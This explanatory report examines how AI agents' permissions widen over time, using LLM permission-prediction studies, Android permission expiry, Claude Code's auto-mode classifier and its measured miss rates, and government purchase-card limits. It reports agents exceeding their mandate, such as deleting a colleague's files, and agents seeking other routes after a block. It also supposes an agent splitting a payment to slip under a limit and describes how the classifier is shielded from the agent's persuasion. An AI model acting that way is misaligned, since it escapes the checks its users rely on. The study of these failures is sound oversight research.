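The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through a paid survey platform and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant spent about 18 minutes "training" an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as filing taxes or finding a film. For each item of data, they could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. Five questions included data that the task did not need, and every question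 carried a warning that this might happen.

On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8 percent of items and "never share" for 10.7 percent. They chose "always share" most often for entertainment (55.6 percent) and least often for finance (22.2 percent). Ninety-seven percent of participants shared at least one item the task did not need. The table splits their answers by whether the task needed the data and whether the participant thought it did.

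| Needed for the task? | Participant thought so? | Always share | Share, ask again | Refuse, ask again | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

Participants shared an unnecessary item more than three-quarters of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38 percent of the time even when they recognised that the task didn't need it. The agent's mistakes made some people more careful. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2 percent when only necessary items appeared to 25.6 percent when unnecessary items appeared as well.

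Wu and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to predict these answers. They gave it each person's earlier decisions, details such as age, education and attitude to privacy, and suggestions from a recommendation system that looks for users with similar histories. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, each time holding back a fifth of the questions and predicting the answers.

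The model was right 85.1 percent of the time. Participants had allowed 5,244 of these requests, so a program that allowed every request would have scored 69.3 percent. With no earlier answers to learn from, the model scored slightly lower, at 66.9 percent, although it did refuse some of the requests that people wanted refused. With one to four earlier answers, it scored 77.7 percent.

The model granted 15.2 percent of the requests that participants had refused (about 350) and refused 14.8 percent of those they had allowed (nearly 780). When it decided only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it decided just 25.9 percent of requests. The user would still have to decide 74 of every 100 requests, and one or two of the 26 automatic decisions would be wrong.

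The model's accuracy varied widely around these averages, both between people and between kinds of data. It was right about every decision for 12.7 percent of participants, but only 49 percent of the time for one person whose willingness to share varied a lot from one area to another. It was usually too cautious with payment details, refusing 87.5 percent of the requests that people had accepted. It tended to be too permissive with social apps, granting 23.3 percent of the requests that people had refused.

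The more serious problem is that the test excluded more than half of all answers, the ones that asked the assistant to check again next time. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, because participants meant those as lasting instructions. The 85.1 percent therefore measures how well the model predicts a yes or no once somebody is ready to settle the question. It does not measure whether the model can recognise the requests on which that person wants to be consulted, which a program that suppresses prompts must do. Low confidence is only a rough sign that someone wants to be asked, since the model may predict with high confidence that the couple would approve a $4,000 payment to the roofer, and they may still want to see it first.

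A high score also shows only that the model's predictions match past answers, not that those answers were wise. The participants had just answered questions about privacy and saw a warning each time, so they were probably paying more attention than somebody in the third month with an agent. A model trained on the couple's last 200 approvals, most of them unread, would learn to approve. Its predictions would then serve as permission, turning the couple's habit into a rule neither of them chose. The record would also stop improving, because the model's answers are not evidence of what the couple want.

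*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested the same idea on phone app requests. Personalised predictions matched the user's decision 70.42 percent of the time. After accounting for users' feedback on the disagreements and for some baseline tasks, the researchers put the success rate between 79 and 99 percent. Users evidently didn't regard all their first answers as final, but they may also have deferred to a plausible machine, as people often do with decision aids. In rare cases the model made a less safe choice than the user had.

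Wu and colleagues accept that users must stay involved, and suggest stricter confidence thresholds for sensitive areas and leaving out kinds of data on which people differ widely. As a further safeguard, the system could use predictions to refuse requests freely but to grant them only below a ceiling that the principal has set, as Zhang and Zhang propose for performance evidence. Refusals need less restriction since a wrong one only gives the couple an extra prompt, while a wrong grant can send their bank details to a stranger.

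*Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a system that also reduces prompts, but without guessing. The user's consent covers later actions only if they fall within the same boundary. In the paper's small user study, earlier consent covered 41.9 percent of the agent's tool calls. All 16 participants preferred ConLeash's answer to a language model's when the two disagreed. A boundary can still be too wide, but the couple can read it and change it.

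### How automatic expiry works

All of these designs depend on somebody paying attention at the right moment. Automatic expiry does not. The Android Open Source Project notes that the average user installs more than 50 apps and leaves many of them unused for long periods, often with their permissions intact. Android 11 began to remove those permissions by default, and Android 12 added "hibernation", which also stops the app from running in the background. On a recent phone the process runs as follows:

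1. Android keeps track of when each app was last used.
2. When an app has gone unused for "a few months", a routine check selects it. Google keeps the period vague on purpose, so that nobody can game it, as a spokesperson confirmed for The Register's *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices* (2021).
3. Android sets the app's run-time permissions to "deny", blocks its background work and push notifications, and clears its temporary files.
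4. A notification tells the user which apps are affected, and the user can open or delete them.
5. If the user opens the app again, it runs, but its permissions stay off until the user grants them afresh.

The last step makes this the clearest example so far of authority that shrinks by default. Nobody has to remember the old grant, and restoring it takes a new decision. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced that Google would extend the permission reset to Android versions 6 to 10 from December 2021. The Register estimated that this would reach about two billion devices.

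Although automatic expiry is used at large scale, there is little evidence of its effect. Neither Visontay and Jiang nor the Android documentation reports how many permissions the system has removed, or how often people granted them again. The closest results come from Google's Chrome browser, which withdraws a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the user hardly ever responds. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reports that tests showed far fewer unwanted notifications and only a minimal change in total clicks, so people lost little that they had been using. But BetaNews's *Google is cutting off noisy websites in Chrome* reports that fewer than one percent of web notifications get any response, and missing a notification matters less than missing a mortgage payment because an agent's permission expired.

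### What "unused" means for an agent

Android's expiry timer applies to the whole app rather than to each permission. If somebody opens a map app every day, the app keeps any microphone permission it holds, even if it last recorded sound two years ago. The couple use their agent every morning for the email summary, so under this rule its authority to pay contractors would never expire.

The definition of use causes more trouble. According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, an app can count as used even if the user does nothing, for instance when another app calls one of its components. That makes sense for a password manager running in the background. But an agent that checks the calendar, bank, shopping account and photo library each morning could keep them all in use indefinitely, including any its owners had forgotten.

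An agent would need a separate expiry clock for each permission, divided by operation and, for payments, by payee. Reading the bank statement should not extend the authority to pay. The clock should also restart only when an action serves something the principal asked for. Android already makes a similar distinction in some cases. According to Android Developers, an app's own scheduled jobs and alarms do not count as use. Software outside the agent has to run the clock and enforce expiry, partly because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes, agents look for alternative routes after a refusal.

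Suppose the couple set the period at 90 days. The agent pays the roofer on 10 July and doesn't deal with him again, so its authority to pay him ends on 8 October. The electricity company bills monthly and stays on the list. Home insurance falls due once a year, so that permission will have lapsed each time and the couple will have to renew it. This adds only one prompt a year, and they are more likely to read it than the fortieth request of the month. In the field experiment by Vance and colleagues, students were also more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings. A three-day period would lose that advantage because it would bring back the frequent requests that people learn to ignore.

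A permission that expires only through disuse will not expire if an agent uses it often, even if the agent uses it badly. An agent that overpays the same supplier every week keeps its permission to pay, because each payment counts as use. A fixed end date, such as access tokens can have, would at least force a review, but the payment amounts also need a separate limit.

Exemptions from automatic expiry also need an end date. Android lets developers ask users to turn off hibernation for apps that have to work in the background, such as one that reports a child's location to a parent. Almost any AI agent could be said to need the same exemption, and a couple who agreed to it once during set-up would again have permissions that last until somebody remembers to revoke them.

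## How permission settings changed in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits the files of a software project and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user's account can do, from running a test to deleting a database. There is more detailed evidence of growing freedom to act for Claude Code than for any other AI agent. Anthropic has published how often people approve the agent's requests, which permissions they save and how often they step in. Outside researchers have tested the software that now reviews many actions in the user's place. A driver with Pilot Assist could only choose how closely to watch, whereas a Claude Code user can also turn off approval requests, and Anthropic can change the default setting.

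### From prompts to a classifier

Until August 2026, new users started in Manual mode, in which Claude Code shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user can allow the action once or save an allow-rule, which permits every later command that matches it. An allow-rule can be as narrow as a single test command or as broad as any command that starts with "python". The Python rule permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

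Claude Code now has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight. A rule that forbids an action blocks it in all six.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands, anything an allow-rule covers | The user decides on each one |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | The user decides on each one |
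| Plan | Research for a plan, but no edits | The user accepts or rejects the plan as a whole |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project folder, anything a narrow allow-rule covers | A classifier decides on each one |
| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode or an allow-rule already permits | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Very little remains to review |

In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

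1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can forbid an action, permit it or require a prompt.
2. Claude Code lets read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. A classifier, which is a second language model, judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user.

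The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the text that its commands return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a command, and keeps hostile instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. However, it also deprives the classifier of context. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

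### What changes as users gain experience

Users let the agent do more without approval as they get used to it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which predates auto mode. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

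The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

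Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described several ways of supervising, such as setting limits beforehand or reviewing the result afterwards, so someone who dismisses every prompt may still read all the code before using it.

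The same figures are also consistent with a loss of oversight. The Decoder pointed out that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Four extra interruptions per hundred turns make up for little of the oversight lost when users no longer approve every action. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Other users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the five most common reasons was that the agent had done something dangerous or unauthorised. Users also interrupt only after the agent has begun, which is soon enough to correct a clumsy bug fix but may be too late to stop it from deleting a database.

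Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from which users kept using Claude Code. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study had to average almost five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run, just as the drivers who kept using Pilot Assist were probably the ones who trusted it. Anthropic also notes that everyone began with manual approval, so some users may only have been changing the setting to match a preference they already had.

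These data can't show which of the two readings is right, because they count approvals and interruptions rather than mistakes caught. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, notes that little is known about whether people who grant more autonomy approve the remaining actions more carefully.

### Approved prompts and saved rules

The figures Anthropic released in August are more direct evidence about users' attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate for prompts at 93 percent, so refusals may have fallen from 7 percent to 3 percent, though the two samples may not be comparable.

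A 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99. The contrast with plans does suggest some carelessness, since the same people evidently object when they are reading. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, and they have no such reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

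Saved rules are stronger evidence, because they show what people allow without reviewing it first. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a saved rule has a very broad one. At some point, 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

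The share of users with a saved shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of this growth occurs because a rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so a user who saved one in March still counts in June. Automatic expiry of unused permissions, as on Android, would not help much, because a developer who uses Python daily would keep a Python rule from expiring.

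### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a dedicated test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the commands to the auto mode classifier.

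The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
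| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about one in twenty of the 116 commands that got past the classifier.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles the habituation that Vance and colleagues found with app warnings, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early in a session. The students in the app experiment did far better at first, but they knew what to look for, whereas the testers didn't know anyone was interested in their answers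 to prompts.

The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and no colleague would suffer if a database disappeared. Developers working on their own projects may well check commands more carefully. Anthropic designed the comparison, paid for it and published it in the announcement that the product would stop asking for permission by default. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often people or the classifier would block harmless ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier beats constant prompting, but observes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

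An independent experiment suggests that people can do considerably better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions exceeded the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach, more than four times the testers' rate, although the actions were less alarming. They had only 18 decisions to make, unwanted actions were common, and each prompt described the action in plain language.

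Developers usually see a raw command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had enabled automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. One was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the damage depends on what the file contains. The couple with the payment agent would have the same problem if a request showed only an account number and an amount.

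Yan also tested rules that people wrote in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the overreach. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of it. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Still, an "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent has made a concrete and plausible proposal, so it sets no limit of its own.

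### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity.

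These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode produced 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode to rule this out.

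People also choose the mode to suit the job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site about three customers, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm than auto mode sessions because the work is riskier, even if manual review is no worse at preventing harm.

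Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic has let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, under contracts that limited what the company could review. A similar arrangement for the flagged sessions would partly answer the objection that Anthropic evaluated its own product.

### Where the classifier fails

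Outside the experiment, the classifier's record is more mixed. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier's quick first stage errs toward blocking, and its slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but it raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

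In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action by hand.

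The independent study *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks whose purpose was clear but whose permitted targets were not. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the tasks' limits. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the overreaching actions it did judge. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so this rate does not contradict the 17 percent miss rate on Anthropic's examples.

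Seven months later, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54 percent), Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80 percent and OpenAI's Codex 93 percent. The checkers also blocked between 10 and 37 percent of permitted actions. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code approved almost no out-of-scope actions, but only because the model refused to answer in every case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

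The cause lay mostly in the requests. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the broken rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed to delete a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved. After the researchers added a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component, Claude Code's checker missed 2 of the 24 actions, down from 16, and wrongly blocked 2 percent of permitted actions, down from 42 percent. When the three agents repeated the tasks with such sentences, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

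A classifier can therefore enforce a mandate far better than it can guess one. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" in conversation, the classifier will block attempts to send code to the shared copy of the project. But Anthropic warns that this instruction can disappear when a long conversation is shortened to save space. A saved rule that forbids pushing does not have that problem.

### A default that the provider changed

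Auto mode went from an option for some customers to the default for most in less than five months. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a preview for teams on 24 March and opened to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, but Manual mode is still the default for unattended scripts and for organisations with a special configuration for US health data.

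The change came with safeguards. The classifier should never approve actions covered by "hard denials", such as sending code or secrets to outside parties, even at the user's request. To take such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the blanket Python rules that many users had saved no longer let commands skip the review. Those rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode, so a developer who switches to Manual mode for a delicate job may see fewer prompts than expected.

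After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Like a Tesla lockout, this takes authority away from the automation, but auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in question. In Anthropic's first description of auto mode, unattended runs ended at that point because there was nobody to ask. Under the current documentation, the agent can't take the blocked action but continues working.

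The list of permitted actions has also changed. The original rules blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone on a team shares. Auto mode now allows this by default in the current project, although it still checks what the push contains, and Anthropic has added many other blocks. A user who accepted auto mode in April would therefore have an agent with different permissions in November, without having changed a setting. Zhang and Zhang would require a grant of authority to list this kind of change in advance.

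Small design choices also tend to reduce oversight. In Manual mode, the prompt to approve a shell command now includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user can approve one command and give up the prompts for the rest of the session with a single keystroke. The first option on the plan approval screen also turns on auto mode. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The February study described those questions as an important kind of oversight and found that the agent asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

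Anthropic chose the new default deliberately, after months of collecting and weighing evidence, so for the company the change was not authority creep. It also had outside firms attack the system. One of them, Apollo Research, tested it before and after improvements, and the classifier's miss rate on these synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Users who had never picked a mode made no comparable decision. When they opened a new session in mid-August, they saw a notice, and the agent stopped asking permission for most things. Anyone who had chosen a different default kept it and was asked at most once about switching.

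The evidence also concerns the typical user, who approves nearly everything. A classifier that stops most dangerous commands is very likely an improvement for that user, even if its true advantage is well below the experiment's 89 versus 13.6 percent. It serves the careful minority less well, but the default is the same for both groups. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Some customers use auto mode only for certain kinds of action. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he uses it for all his own coding but reviews every comment on a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people.

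The October extension goes furthest beyond the evidence. Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code, where programmers can test the output and usually restore an earlier version. An agent in a general-purpose app may send a letter to a landlord, which nobody can undo. Vorwerck reports that auto mode lets Claude Code work nine times longer between interruptions than the old default did. That is convenient for overnight coding, but a household might prefer to hear from its agent more often.

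### Evidence from other agents

The clearest independent sign of weakening review comes from people who check code agents have finished writing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and Codex in public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

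Better code could explain part of this, since the agents received updates during the seven months and the researchers had no direct measure of quality. But approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and the size of the pull requests hardly changed. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. They were also much more selective than someone who approves 97 percent of prompts, since they still turned down or only commented on more than half of the agents' work.

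Meanwhile, agents can do more with each approval. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein separated tools that read data or reason about it from tools that act, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show how often agents called a tool or whether a person approved the call. Agents' reach widened, but supervision may also have become closer.

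Studies of other products mostly examine what people use agents for. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) covers adoption, tasks and depth of use for OpenAI's Codex. A 2025 analysis by a different Yang and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that productivity and learning tasks dominate usage data from the AI search company Perplexity. These findings don't show whether people check agents less over time. An approval rate would also be hard to compute for Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Comet carries on by itself once the user has started it, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations.

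## Spending limits on US government purchase cards and UK contactless cards

The classifier in Claude Code has to work out what a command would do before allowing or blocking it. A spending limit is much simpler to enforce, because a bank only has to compare a payment with a number. Two long-running schemes show how well such limits work and how they change over the years. The limits on US government purchase cards restrain employees who buy supplies on their agency's behalf. Those on UK contactless cards mainly restrain thieves, since anyone holding the card can pay without a PIN. The couple's payment agent carries both risks, because it may overspend on its own or pay a forged invoice.

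### How a purchase card limits an employee

A purchase card is a charge card that an agency gives to an employee, such as a clerk who orders supplies for a hospital ward, and the agency pays the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* traces part of the cards' growth to a 1994 law that exempted purchases of up to $100,000 from some procurement laws. Agencies then no longer needed procurement officials for small purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Audit Guide* (2003) puts spending through card programmes at about $15 billion in fiscal year 2002.

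An agency can control each card in four ways:

- a single-purchase limit, which is a per-transaction limit on what the employee can buy at once;
- a monthly limit, which is a cumulative limit on the total;
- blocked merchant types, such as casinos, which the bank recognises from the category code that every seller has;
- an approving official, a colleague who authorises purchases and checks that somebody has matched the charges to the monthly statement.

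The bank applies the limits and merchant blocks automatically, but the approving official has to pay attention.

Merchant blocks work only if the bank knows who the seller is. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tells cardholders to avoid PayPal and similar services unless no other seller is available, because these services don't always disclose who supplied the goods. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) found about 2,000 potentially unauthorised payments through such services in a year, worth $2.6 million. An AI agent that shops through an online marketplace could get past a merchant block in the same way.

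### The US threshold from 1994 to 2025

The single-purchase limit usually depends on the micro-purchase threshold, the most a federal employee can generally spend on a purchase without seeking competing offers. The dates and amounts below come from the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. The third column adjusts the original $2,500 by the US consumer price index.

| In force from | Threshold | $2,500 adjusted for inflation | Reason for the change |
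|---|---|---|---|
| December 1994 | $2,500 | $2,500 | New rule |
| September 2006 | $3,000 | about $3,400 | Inflation adjustment |
| October 2015 | $3,500 | about $4,000 | Inflation adjustment |
| August 2020 | $10,000 | about $4,300 | Increase by Congress |
| October 2025 | $15,000 | about $5,400 | Inflation adjustment |

For 25 years the threshold rose slightly less than prices, and then it nearly tripled in a single increase. It is now six times its original level, while prices have slightly more than doubled.

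The latest rise in the threshold, from $10,000 to $15,000, exceeded inflation. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), which announced the rise, says that the law requires an inflation adjustment every five years and that the purpose is to maintain the status quo. Prices had risen by about 30 percent since Congress chose $10,000 in December 2017, which would make the threshold about $13,000. But the law rounds amounts of this size to the nearest $5,000, so the threshold rose by 50 percent. According to the notice, agencies had been making about 562,000 awards a year under the old threshold, and the new one would cover another 49,000, or about 9 percent more.

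Other limits have hardly changed. The threshold is still $2,000 for most construction work and $2,500 for many services, because the law excludes both from inflation adjustments. The threshold for emergencies such as a major disaster is $25,000 inside the United States. The scheme is therefore a graded mandate based on both the kind of purchase and its size.

GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from the office that runs the card programme, tells agencies that they don't have to set purchase limits at the maximum the threshold allows and should consider what they need. Agencies that follow this advice look at their own spending before raising a card's limit. If an agency instead raises every card to $15,000, it gives its employees more authority without reviewing how they used the old limit.

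### Split purchases

Cardholders can get around a single-purchase limit by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. Federal rules forbid this, but auditors keep finding it. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a VA cardholder who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, just under the $3,000 limit then in force, and made another purchase 22 minutes later. Investigators sampled 130 purchases at the cardholder's medical centre and found that 37 were splits.

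The VA inspector general's 2024 assessment covers the whole department, where 11,846 cardholders spent $5.5 billion in 6.5 million transactions in the year to June 2023. The reviewers searched for cases in which one person used one card several times on the same day and spent more than $10,000 in total. They found 12,144 cases, involving more than 47,000 transactions and $188 million. These made up 0.73 percent of all transactions and 3.43 percent of the money, so the reviewers rated the risk as low. They didn't check how many of the cases were actual split purchases, and some may have been unrelated purchases. The search would also miss a purchase spread over two days or shared with a colleague.

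Some employees split purchases without meaning to evade anything. The VA Office of Inspector General (2017) describes staff who had been ordering restroom supplies under a contract. When the contract expired, their authority to place these orders lapsed, but their cards still worked and they kept placing similar orders out of habit. These orders now counted as split purchases. The approving officials saw the same routine orders year after year and did not question them.

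In another case, managers and cardholders assumed they could buy the same construction work repeatedly as long as each job was in a different room or building. The VA Office of Inspector General traced this belief to a training session in 2010 or 2011. All the cardholders and approving officials completed their required training in 2014 and 2015 but still followed the old advice. No one had decided to raise the construction limit, but in practice it had stopped applying. The bank's automatic check on each payment couldn't prevent this authority creep among people.

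AI agents could reach the same result faster. If the bank declines a $900 payment to the roofer because the limit is $500, an agent trying to finish its task may send $450 for tiles and $450 for labour, and both descriptions could be true.

### Officials with too many cards to review

The approving official is supposed to notice such patterns, but needs enough time to do so. VA policy allows an official at most 25 card accounts, or 40 for cards that buy prosthetics. In the 2024 assessment, 26 officials were above the limit of 25. They were responsible for 787 accounts and about 240,800 transactions in the year, or roughly 37 transactions per official per working day. Fourteen officials exceeded the prosthetics limit, with 640 accounts and about 326,400 transactions. Each had about 93 transactions to review per working day, or one every five minutes if they did nothing else.

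VA's limit is based on the number of accounts, although the federal guidance it draws on also mentions transaction volume. Counting accounts works reasonably well for people, since a VA cardholder averages about 550 purchases a year, but an AI agent could make that many in an afternoon with one account. A company that assigns 25 agents to each supervisor would comply with VA's policy but have almost no review of its agents' purchases.

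Auditors have long found weak approval, even when officials had fewer cards to oversee. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2002) reported that Air Force controls failed to prevent splitting and that cardholders who misused their cards did not face strong discipline. The Air Force introduced automated checks on how many cardholders each official supervised. In 2008 GAO checked government-wide for proof that an official had authorised each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. According to Nextgov's *GAO report outlines purchase card abuses* (2008), almost half of the transactions did not meet this standard.

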